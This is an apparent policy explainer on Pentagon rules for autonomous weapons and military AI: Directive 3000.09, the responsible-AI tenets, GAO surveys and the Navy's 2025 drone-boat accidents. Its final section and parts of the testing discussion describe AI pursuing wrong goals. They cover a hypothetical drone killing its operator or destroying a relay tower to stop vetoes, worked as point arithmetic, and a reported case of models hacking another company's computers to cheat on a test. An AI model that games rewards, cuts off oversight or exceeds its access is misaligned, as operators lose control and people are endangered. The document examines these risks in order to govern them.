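The Pentagon issued its main rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, when no fully autonomous weapon had caused a disaster. Britain, by contrast, set up its military air-safety regulator after a fire had killed 14 men. The directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. Since 2021, the Pentagon has relied on six principles in a memo to guide its use of military AI more broadly. In October 2026, GAO reported that officials on four of the ten projects it surveyed said their requirements did not match those principles.

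### A directive without a disaster

The pressure for the directive came from inside the Pentagon. Paul Scharre, whose *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) is a commentary on the current version, led the working group that drafted the original. The international campaign to ban such weapons launched publicly in April 2013, five months after the directive came out.

The directive names no accident, so one can only infer which failures its drafters had in mind. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a failure as a loss of function or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Its listed causes include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding errors and lost communications. American forces had experienced all four by 2012, on the *Vincennes* and in Patriot batteries. The Patriot shootdowns of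 2003 are the most likely influence, because Scharre later wrote about them at length.

The directive's definition of failure is broader than the standard the Navy applied in 1988, when its inquiry cleared Aegis because it had "functioned as designed". On a natural reading, a weapon that works as designed but not as intended has still failed. That would cover both the Watchkeeper landing software and an AI system that pursues the wrong goal.

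The rules were easy to adopt because they did not stop any existing programme. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. Officials probably found it easier to agree on limits for weapons that nobody was about to buy. The Bureau of Ordnance and the Sergeant York's managers, by contrast, had already spent years on the projects they were defending.

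### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target:

| Category | Who selects the target | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator picks a particular target or group | A homing missile fired at a chosen tank | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage | Patriot in automatic mode | Not for certain defensive uses against equipment |
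| Other autonomous | The weapon, without further human action | A munition that searches an area by itself | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |

The exempt defensive uses include protecting bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Patriot would therefore not need the senior review, although its automatic mode had probably contributed to a Navy pilot's death. The drafters exempted such defences because they were already in service and nobody can approve every shot at a salvo of missiles. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's standards for testing, training and clear displays.

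The directive requires all the weapons it covers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", so a commander might exercise judgement by approving each shot, or by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The same rule can therefore cover both a torpedo and a missile defence system, but it is hard to test because two reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same weapon. Hawley's standard for Patriot was stricter, because it ruled out approving a launch merely on the computer's recommendation.

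Many people have misread the directive as a ban on autonomous weapons. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a person to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". The directive exempted many weapons in his own field even from senior review, provided an operator could intervene. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found officials, think tanks and world leaders still citing a requirement that did not exist. As Lawfare explains, the directive does not prohibit any type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra scrutiny. The rule is vague, and the misreading may have discouraged some officers from proposing useful defences.

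### One loitering munition from proposal to waiver

A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. In the simplest design, an operator watches the video, picks out a target such as a tank and orders the munition to hit it. This design is semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target, although the munition may wait for a good moment to strike. The Council on Foreign Relations also draws this distinction.

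The Army prefers a second design, in which the operator marks a box ten kilometres on each side on the map and the munition attacks any enemy tank it recognises there. The operator chooses only a type of target. Under the directive, even a particular model of tank is too general to count as a "specific target group", so this munition is autonomous. It would need the same approval even if it also had a manual mode. The defensive exemptions do not apply because the munition is meant for attack.

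Before formal development, the Army must submit the design to the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and to the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify that the munition can stay within the area and time its commander intends, and that it will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot. They also check how the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, such as a tractor in a field. The Army also needs a preliminary legal review and plans for realistic testing.

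The munition then goes through developmental and operational testing. Before the Army can field it, the panel reviews it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the research chief. This time the panel needs evidence instead of plans. The munition must have been tested under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to fool it. The panel must also verify that operators understand its limits, that engineers can reprogram it quickly, and that somebody will monitor it for changes in its data, surroundings or use.

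A year later, the Army wants the munition to attack rocket launchers as well, and to work in forest instead of desert. A change in targets, surroundings, missions, algorithms or expected countermeasures requires another two rounds of approval only if it is substantial enough to take the weapon outside its original approval. The directive does not quantify "substantial". The Army itself has to recognise that a change is substantial and submit the weapon, though it can ask a working group for advice. A programme office with a deadline has a reason to describe a change as minor.

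If the munition is urgently needed in a war, any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. As the directive is worded, the waiver does not cancel the separate duties to test the munition and review its legality.

### Testing software that changes

The directive's chapter on testing applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however it is bought and whether or not the operational test office oversees it. On paper, this closes the gap that the law leaves for "middle tier" purchases. The services must carry out realistic tests and analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", or behaviour nobody designed or expected.

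Changes made to the system after initial operational testing need appropriate testing too. Engineers have to check that new software has not weakened any critical safety feature, using simulation and automated tests where they can. They must also look for new "operating states". Watchkeeper's computer, for example, had one state for flight and another for the ground. A new state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require another operational test of the whole weapon. With Watchkeeper, testers making such a check would have been led to examine the moment when the computer registered that the drone had landed.

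This method is harder to apply to a trained neural network. Retraining a target recogniser with pictures of forests could change how it responds to a vehicle in the desert, even though the munition's list of operating states (searching, tracking or attacking) stayed the same. Testers would need to repeat the old desert trials as well as run new ones in the forest, and they could not tell from the list which trials mattered most.

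The directive has no separate rule for weapons that keep learning in use. If each update counts as a change, a munition that adjusted itself after every flight would need testing after every flight. The practical answer is to freeze its learning in the field and have engineers release tested versions. The directive also requires that AI weapons can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data, partly so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour. The Patriot clock error shows why quick corrections matter. But frequent updates also create more work for testers, and the faster engineers work, the more tempting it is to retest only the part they meant to change.

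These testing rules would not reliably reveal that a system had learned the wrong goal. A munition meant to attack tanks might learn to attack hot engines instead. If tanks were the only vehicles with hot engines on the test range, it would hit every target. A tester who parked a warm tractor beside a cold tank would find the fault, and the rules on realism and countermeasures encourage that kind of trial. But they do not direct testers to work out which other goals could have produced the same results, or to check whether a system can recognise a test.

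The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for further guidance on testing the AI in weapons. In December 2024 the operational test office issued a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The directive requires that office to set standards for later changes and for collecting data from weapons in service. It assigned those duties before the office lost about half its civilian posts.

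### The 2023 revision

Pentagon officials updated the directive in May 2017 but left the wording largely unchanged, according to C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?*. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, told the outlet of a later discussion about whether to revise it, saying, "We came to no conclusion."

The full revision in January 2023 lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added the Pentagon's principles for AI ethics, a flow chart for determining whether a weapon needs senior review, and the working group that advises the services. The group includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that these additions made the process easier to follow without imposing major new limits.

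Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty on such weapons, agreed that the revision had not radically changed the policy but saw this as a failing. The new version was looser in one respect, because it exempted supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, while the 2012 text had exempted only defences for crewed vehicles and staffed bases. The flow chart was still an improvement, because an officer who misunderstands the rules may avoid a permitted weapon or fail to submit one that needs approval.

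### Secret reviews and software outside the rules

Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the senior review is, or whether officials ever refuse a weapon. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. Human Rights Watch reported that when campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had gone through it since, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The Pentagon has good reason to keep a new munition's weaknesses secret, but it could publish how many weapons it has approved, rejected or sent back without revealing what any of them can do.

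Congress has asked for some of this information. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 ordered regular reports on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, and the fiscal 2026 act required the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers from the directive. Notification does not let Congress block a waiver, but it makes it harder for officials to make emergency exceptions routine unnoticed. The notification requirement does not apply when a service decides its weapon needs no review, because the service then doesn't have to ask for a waiver.

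The directive also excludes much military AI. It does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion covers most stand-alone software that only recommends targets. For instance, the Pentagon's Maven project picks out objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. If people then choose a target and order an aircraft to attack it, the directive may cover the aircraft and its bombs, but it does not cover the software that suggested the target.

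Drawing the line there is defensible, because three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not review every program that sorts pictures. But the danger does not depend on whether the software and the weapon are in the same machine. In 2003 a computer mislabelled the Tornado, and the crew that shot it down approved the launch themselves. A staff officer with hundreds of suggested targets and little time may rely on the software just as heavily.

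### The directive's status in late 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update its autonomous weapons directive. That period ended around September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished the revision, and the latest version with publicly confirmed text dates from January 2023.

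The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put the senior review into law. Its draft defence act for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June, would also specify some of what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Republican majority accepted text that closely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, so the review has support in both parties.

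The draft relies on the operational test office to check that the weapons work against a real enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress had not settled the matter by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to include strong safeguards.

### The responsible-AI tenets

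The Pentagon developed its general AI guidance separately. In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Being governable includes having a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In May 2021 the deputy secretary issued a memo with six "foundational tenets" for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, troops' trust in the AI they use, AI development and purchasing, checks on requirements, cooperation with partners, and the workforce.

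A plan published in 2022 divided this work into 64 tasks, and the Pentagon had not finished 29 of them by April 2026. The Pentagon argued that responsible AI would speed up adoption, because troops use a system sooner if they trust it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, explains that CDAO provides the policy and guidance, while the services and agencies carry it out and find their own staff and money.

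The central offices also became weaker. A council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, because officials were busy with other projects such as a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that cooperation would have helped to solve. CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. CDAO reported directly to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the research chief. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy emphasised speed.

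### Ten projects

GAO surveyed ten services, commands and agencies between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, software that carries out a series of steps by itself. The main results appear in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

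| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 4 said theirs were not aligned with the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after fielding | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps to set them up |

The six offices that said they had identified risks may well have been doing their job better than the four that said they had found none.

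Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. A research team may have no plan for monitoring because it does not yet know whether anyone will use its system. Most of the teams had also taken at least initial steps on all six tenets. But being at an early stage is a weaker excuse for requirements that ignore the tenets, since requirements are cheapest to change early. The Army began producing the Sergeant York under a contract that specified the wrong things.

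The ten projects surveyed cannot represent the whole Pentagon, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. The survey also took place almost entirely while the coordinating council was not meeting, so the system may have been working worse than usual. GAO updated its summaries of the projects to March 2026, but the survey answers date from summer 2025.

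Two survey comments describe problems that a better-run council would not solve by itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps said the responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. The Air Force said companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. British investigators had a similar difficulty with Watchkeeper's software. If the Air Force cannot learn how a model was trained, it will struggle to guess what wrong goal the model might have acquired.

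GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter, including how often it should meet, and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed by e-mail but had carried out neither recommendation by 22 October, which was only eight days after publication and too soon to judge its response. GAO's earlier request for a timetable for defining the Pentagon's AI workforce provides better evidence. According to GAO, the department produced a plan in August 2024 but had sent no further information by September 2025.

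### What an order secures that a memo does not

Czyz told NPR that the tenets were a memo without the force of a departmental instruction, although the Pentagon had signalled that its staff should carry them out. A project manager who neglects them can continue without anyone's permission. The directive, by contrast, requires three named officials to approve the imagined munition before the Army can field it, and to verify that a monitoring system is in place. A manager who answered "don't know" about monitoring, as three did in the survey, would not have met that condition.

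The directive also makes part of the memo mandatory for weapons. Their AI must be consistent with the ethical principles and with the 2022 plan that puts the tenets into practice. Target-recognition software built into a munition must therefore meet standards that are only guidance when the same software runs on an analyst's computer. But the Pentagon had left nearly half of the plan's tasks unfinished, so reviewers may find that the tool or standard they are supposed to apply does not exist yet.

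No published survey shows how well programmes follow the directive, so it would be wrong to conclude that orders work and memos fail. A memo can also cover hundreds of very different projects without delaying harmless ones until three senior officials can meet. Guidance may be enough for a program that predicts when trucks need servicing, but it is too weak for software that shapes decisions about whom to attack.

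The directive is the Pentagon's own order, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review it requires. Putting the review into law would make it harder to abandon, but officials could still remove most of the staff who carry it out, as they did at the Pentagon's test office, whose duties are set by law.

In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO found that Pentagon officials were not ready to share lessons from their purchases because no policy had required them to collect any. For autonomous weapons, the Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would cover incidents like that of the runaway supply truck, which hit nobody, if the vehicle was armed.

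## The US Navy's drone boat accidents of 2025

The US Navy had at least three accidents between May and July 2025 while testing small boats that navigate without a crew. In May, a group of boats stopped responding to commands, and sailors spent the night towing them ashore. In June, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated, capsized the towboat and threw its captain into a California harbour. In July, one drone boat ran over another at sea. None of the accidents seriously injured anyone, and trials are the best time to discover faults. It is harder to establish what the Navy learned from them.

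### Boats from one company, software from another

Ukraine's success with drone boats against Russia's Black Sea Fleet persuaded American commanders that they needed them too. According to a Reuters investigation published in August 2025, Ukraine's boats cost about $250,000 each and work mainly by remote control. The Pentagon wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, and was prepared to pay up to a few million dollars for each. Its $1 billion Replicator programme, which began in 2023, had until August 2025 to deliver thousands of air and sea drones.

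The main boat in the trials was the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat from BlackSea Technologies. Two other companies, L3Harris and Anduril, each wrote software to steer it. BlackSea's competitor Saronic supplied a slightly larger boat, the Corsair. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, acquired systems for the tests, while a Navy office bought the GARCs. Buying boats and software separately lets the Pentagon replace poor software without replacing the boat, but it also means every command has to pass between products from different companies.

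### What went wrong in each accident

A Wall Street Journal investigation, quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, made the May failure public. The Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which left them adrift in the path of other vessels. Towing them ashore took until 9 a.m. the next day. Keegan's summary of the investigation, *WSJ*, puts the number that shut down at more than a dozen, while Anduril says "several". Idling may have been a deliberate safety feature, since stopping is often the safest response to a bad command, but a dozen motionless boats in the middle of an exercise are also dangerous.

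Four sailors then issued an unusually blunt warning in a routine follow-up report. They accused Anduril's representatives of misleading the military and described continuous violations of safety and security. They warned of extreme danger to personnel, including possible deaths, unless someone corrected the software's configuration immediately and had it vetted. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, which may be true, but the sailors were warning about future harm.

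The June 23 accident happened at 3:28 p.m. in Channel Islands Harbor. The Navy's technical command for information warfare attributed it to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy command did not answer when asked whether the engine command came from a person or a technical fault.

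Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in her book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Towboats were taking several GARCs out of the harbour with their engines in neutral. As a precaution, the autonomy software was supposed to stay off until the boats were well out to sea. One GARC running L3Harris's software switched into autonomous mode anyway. The software required it to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to its towboat. The GARC sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until the towboat capsized. The GARC then turned back and headed rapidly towards the towboat's captain in the water, for reasons nobody has explained. A second captain steered his boat between them, and a third boat picked the man up. The episode lasted three minutes.

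A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message disabling the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. Manson accurately calls this a "fat-finger mistake", but the design also contributed. One mistaken message could remove the lock while people were within reach of the boat, and the towboat's captain had no way to take control. Removing the lock should not by itself have started the boat, and the published accounts do not explain what switched the autonomous mode on. The distance rule made sense in open water, but a boat under tow could not obey it. Watchkeeper's landing software also had instructions that did not fit the situation.

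In the July accident, a Corsair stalled during a demonstration off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a GARC hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stationary boat as a Corsair by its appearance.

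A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had combined to cause both the June and July accidents. These included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. This is one anonymous source, and the Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, but the explanation fits what Manson describes. The available evidence separates the causes as follows:

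| Accident | Software | People | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: boats stop | Boats using Lattice reject inputs and idle | Sailors allege safety violations and misleading advice from Anduril | Unclear why the boats rejected the inputs |
| June: towboat capsizes | Distance rule takes no account of a tow rope | Operator disables the lock by mistake | Breakdown between boat and autonomy software, according to one source |
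| July: collision | Corsair stalls; unclear why the GARC did not avoid it | Some human error, not specified | Same source reports the same kind of breakdown |

The May and June accidents involved different companies' software, so correcting Lattice as the sailors demanded would not have prevented the capsizing. A review of the whole operation, including how boats receive commands and who can stop them, might have prevented it.

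### Repairs, a paused contract and a new office

The organisers of the June exercise immediately held a safety stand-down. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. Competing companies also began to share safety lessons. The design changes were a better remedy than telling operators to be careful. By comparison, ten years after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, the Navy was still testing an improved display. However, the published accounts of the June accident do not describe a test of the button or the new display, so the evidence that its lesson was learned is incomplete.

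After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. Neither side explained the pause, although L3Harris defended the safety of its product. By August, the Navy's drone boat office, Program Executive Office Unmanned and Small Combatants, was also under review because of a series of setbacks. Its chief, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, had lost his post in May, before the capsizing and the collision. Reuters connects his removal to a complaint that the Navy's inspector general had upheld, so it does not show that anyone held a commander responsible for the accidents.

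In December 2025 the Navy put its drones under a new office for robotic and autonomous systems. Its first head, Rebecca Gassler, told senators in April 2026 that about 20 programme offices had previously shared the work (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). A single office should make it easier to find someone who can act on a warning. Gassler also expected to stay for four to six years, longer than a typical programme manager, which would address Dyson's complaint that officers move on before anybody can check their remedies. But by December 2026 *Textron wins US Navy contracts for Aerosonde drone services* (Singsit, 2026) was calling the organisation a "Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager", which could mean another reorganisation or only a new title.

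### From speedboats to ships

The Navy kept buying drone boats after the accidents. Congress had already provided almost $5 billion for autonomous vessels in July 2025, including $174 million for a centre to test autonomy. At the April hearing, senators mostly pressed the Navy to move faster. Rick Scott, who chaired it, complained that some admirals opposed innovation and that the Navy had planned to stop funding small drone boats. Gassler said the technology had matured and "the constraint is no longer engineering". She said her office was buying small boats "literally right off the line" and had received some within a week.

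The Navy cancelled a programme for medium-sized vessels that would have spent another 12 to 18 months on prototypes. Instead, it invited companies to demonstrate vessels they had already developed and compete for production contracts. Bidding closed on 17 April 2026. On 29 September, the Navy ordered 30 vessels at about $40 million each (Ceder, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*, 2026). The orders went to Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic after tests at sea (Naval Today, *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels*, 2026).

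Saronic's 180-foot ship went through more than 140 scenarios at sea before the company got its contract, according to Schuler (2026), in *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel*. This was a better sequence than the Army followed with the Sergeant York gun, which it ordered before the gun had passed a realistic test. The ship's trial was substantial, but it could still miss rare faults. A fault with a one in 100 chance of appearing in each scenario would not appear in any of 140 scenarios about a quarter of the time. The Pentagon's independent test office, which might ask for more trials, lost about half its civilian posts in 2025.

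There is no public evidence that the 2025 accidents led the Navy to demand these tests. Gassler said the new approach was meant to get ships at least a year sooner. The officials did describe how an older, expensive failure had changed what they wanted to buy. The littoral combat ship, a small warship with exchangeable equipment, had combined new hulls, new systems and a new way of fitting them together. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, who sets the requirements for the Navy's surface ships, said all that newness "collapsed under its own weight". For the drone ships, he wants existing equipment in standard shipping containers, with standard connections for power, cooling water and data.

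The small boats also stayed in use. In the summer of 2026, an armed GARC with Anduril's software struck a retired 820-foot warship during a multinational exercise, according to Sandboxx (2026). By then Corsairs had attacked an Iranian submarine repair facility, and BlackSea was finishing about one GARC a day. Manson writes that at the time of the June 2025 accident, Replicator's creators had not been comfortable putting live ammunition on any uncrewed vessel. The boats had become more useful within a year, but a successful attack on a stationary hulk does not show that they had become safer around friendly vessels.

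### The makers' case for failing often

Anduril replied to the Wall Street Journal that "we do fail … a lot", and that it does so on purpose. The company says more than 200 engineers carry out thousands of tests a year at six sites, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Anduril argues that large exercises are the right place to find faults because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. It says that after the boats went idle, engineers fixed the software and testing resumed. It would rather give troops an "85 percent solution" now than a perfect one too late.

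Much of Anduril's argument is persuasive. The Bureau of Ordnance avoided embarrassing failures by firing almost no live torpedoes before the war, and submarine crews discovered the faults in combat instead. A company that never reports a failed test is probably not testing hard enough. But the argument does not address the sailors' most serious charge, that Anduril's representatives had misled them. Frequent failure is useful only if the people nearby know what might fail. Anduril also has a commercial interest in persuading the Pentagon to accept unfinished products.

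Ukraine provides the strongest evidence for learning by rapid fielding. Its drone units can deal directly with manufacturers instead of sending every complaint through a headquarters. A pilot who loses a drone to jamming can send the maker the video and flight data, and the maker can change a radio frequency or an antenna and send a new version back to the same unit. This removes most of the steps that NATO's procedure puts between the person who notices a fault and the person who can repair it. Ukraine has also given units points for strikes they can confirm on video. Units can spend these points on drones in a government-run online market, so a manufacturer whose drones stop working loses customers.

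The American company Anduril says it has kept engineers in Ukraine almost continuously, at its own expense, to watch its drones in use, collect data and install updates. It acknowledges that its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war, when jamming cut many drones' hit rates to between 10 and 15 percent. The company substantially redesigned Ghost, and the new version met tougher standards in Ukraine and in American tests. Ukraine withdrew Altius from the battlefield, according to the Journal's reporting. Both outcomes are useful to a buyer, and a unit that can quickly reject a bad drone does not have to wait for an inquiry to confirm the problem.

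### When rapid fielding works

This method depends on using equipment often. A fault that appears on one outing in 100 has a 26 percent chance of showing up in 30 outings, but a 95 percent chance in 300. Ukrainian units can reach 300 flights quickly. A navy that uses its drone boats only in occasional exercises will learn more slowly, even if its engineers are willing to update the software.

The user also has to be able to see the failure. A pilot watching a video feed usually knows when a drone has missed, and a capsized towboat is obvious. Users would be much less likely to notice a boat that searched half its assigned area and reported the whole area clear. Rapid fielding could spread such a fault to hundreds of boats before anyone found it.

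Updates have to reach the boats quickly, and someone has to check that they work. A company can send new software to a whole fleet in a day, but any mistake in it spreads just as fast. The physical button had to be installed on each boat separately, but a mistaken message cannot trigger it.

Finally, the force has to be able to afford its losses. One of the Navy's new medium vessels costs as much as 160 Ukrainian drone boats, so the Navy cannot lose many of these vessels to find out what is wrong. The danger to people matters even more. Ukraine accepts risks because Russia is attacking it and waiting also gets people killed, but the captain in Channel Islands Harbor was doing a routine towing job in peacetime.

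The Navy's small boats meet these conditions fairly well, provided that crews keep their distance until the software has proved reliable. The medium ships need slower and more careful testing. Ukraine's experience does not show that moving quickly is equally desirable for both.

### Lessons that nobody has to collect

A unit and a manufacturer can fix a particular drone by working together directly, but other buyers do not learn from this what went wrong. In April 2026 GAO reported on 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and found that none of the agencies had a policy requiring officials to collect lessons from such purchases. The four Pentagon projects in the sample did not include the drone boats, and GAO looked mainly at contracts, data rights and testing requirements, so the report does not explain the accidents. It does show that other buyers could not count on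 finding lessons from them.

Some of GAO's best examples come from civilian agencies. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a program for assessing disaster damage often could not distinguish between types of dwelling. They told the supplier but did not document the problem, and the agency extended the supplier's work for another year. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned a suicide-prevention program because it was not enough of an improvement to justify its cost. Its officials did not record what they had learned either, although the department was buying other AI systems for the same purpose.

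The Pentagon's Maven image-analysis project shows that teams can learn without a central rule. Its early contracts had such vague requirements that officials could not hold suppliers to account for weekly deliveries. The team began adding performance measures to later contracts and giving several companies small contracts to test their products before making a larger commitment. These were useful improvements, but officials at every agency GAO examined said they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI.

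GAO recommended that the Pentagon and the other three agencies require officials to collect lessons and submit them to a shared government repository. All four agreed. GAO still listed every recommendation as open in July 2026, though three months is a short time for a large department to change its policy. According to GAO, an older request for Pentagon-wide guidance on buying AI was also only partly fulfilled, so agreement alone is weak evidence that the Pentagon will act.

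Requiring people to record lessons would not by itself make them candid. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones to examine why the armed forces are slow to adopt AI. Drawing on interviews with American officials, Ukrainian soldiers, companies and academics, Steckler blames entrenched habits, slow political and bureaucratic processes, and a weakened industrial base. He thinks these obstacles will be hard to remove quickly without a threat to the country's existence, which the United States, unlike Ukraine, does not face.

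Steckler wants the Pentagon to accept more risk, discard failures quickly and create feedback systems that "reward candor". The four sailors' report shows why the last of these matters. The Journal found their comments unusual for such a document, which suggests that sailors with similar worries do not often write them down. Steckler also argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight instead of gutting them, because troops will not use AI they do not trust. He wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster, so his support for oversight carries some weight. He does not think the Pentagon can safely wait for a major war to make these changes urgent, because it would then have to redesign its training, supply lines and doctrine while fighting.

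## Warnings that AI systems pursue the wrong goals, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference in London that a simulated drone had killed its operator for getting in its way. He soon withdrew the story because nobody had run such a simulation. Researchers have since produced much better evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue goals their makers did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's computers to cheat on a test. By then the Pentagon had decided to field new models within 30 days of their release and to tolerate what Defense Secretary Hegseth called "imperfect alignment". Congress and the president also ordered work on testing and controlling AI, but little of that work had produced public results by December 2026.

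### A simulation that never took place

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, a test pilot and the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, warned about this kind of failure at the Royal Aeronautical Society's summit. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) quotes his account of a drone whose trainers gave it points for destroying surface-to-air missiles. He said the drone killed its operator because it lost points whenever the operator told it to spare a missile. When the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, he said, the drone instead destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. Hamilton argued that nobody should discuss military AI without discussing ethics.

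The story spread quickly, and on 2 June the society corrected its account of the talk. According to the notice quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, Hamilton "mis-spoke" and the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that the service had ever run such a simulation. But Hamilton stood by the warning, saying in Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to know that this was "a plausible outcome".

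As a thought experiment, the story is a fair description of specification gaming. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and the operator vetoes three of them. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, while one that kills the operator first earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator makes obeying score higher, but destroying the communications tower still earns 100. If the trainers penalise that too, training will favour any other way of blocking the vetoes. Awarding points only for targets the operator has approved would be better, because a drone that cut off the operator would then earn nothing more.

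That remedy also exposes a gap in the story, because the operator gave final approval for each strike in early reports. If the drone could not fire without approval, killing the operator would have ended its mission. The story makes sense only if the drone could fire unless somebody stopped it, as Patriot can in automatic mode. A programmer would also have had to include the operator and the tower in the simulation as things the drone could destroy. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, told DefenseScoop that trained systems often do surprising things, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controllers. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before it lost.

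The correction weakened the warning more than it needed to. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought "the damage was done" despite the quick retractions. People who already distrusted the military believed the story, while those who wanted to dismiss the danger could point out that the test had never happened. Shanahan also thought that the scenario could not have happened as Hamilton described it, and that the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". His confidence in the review was optimistic, since the directive does not require testers to look for wrong goals and no weapon was publicly known to have been through the senior review.

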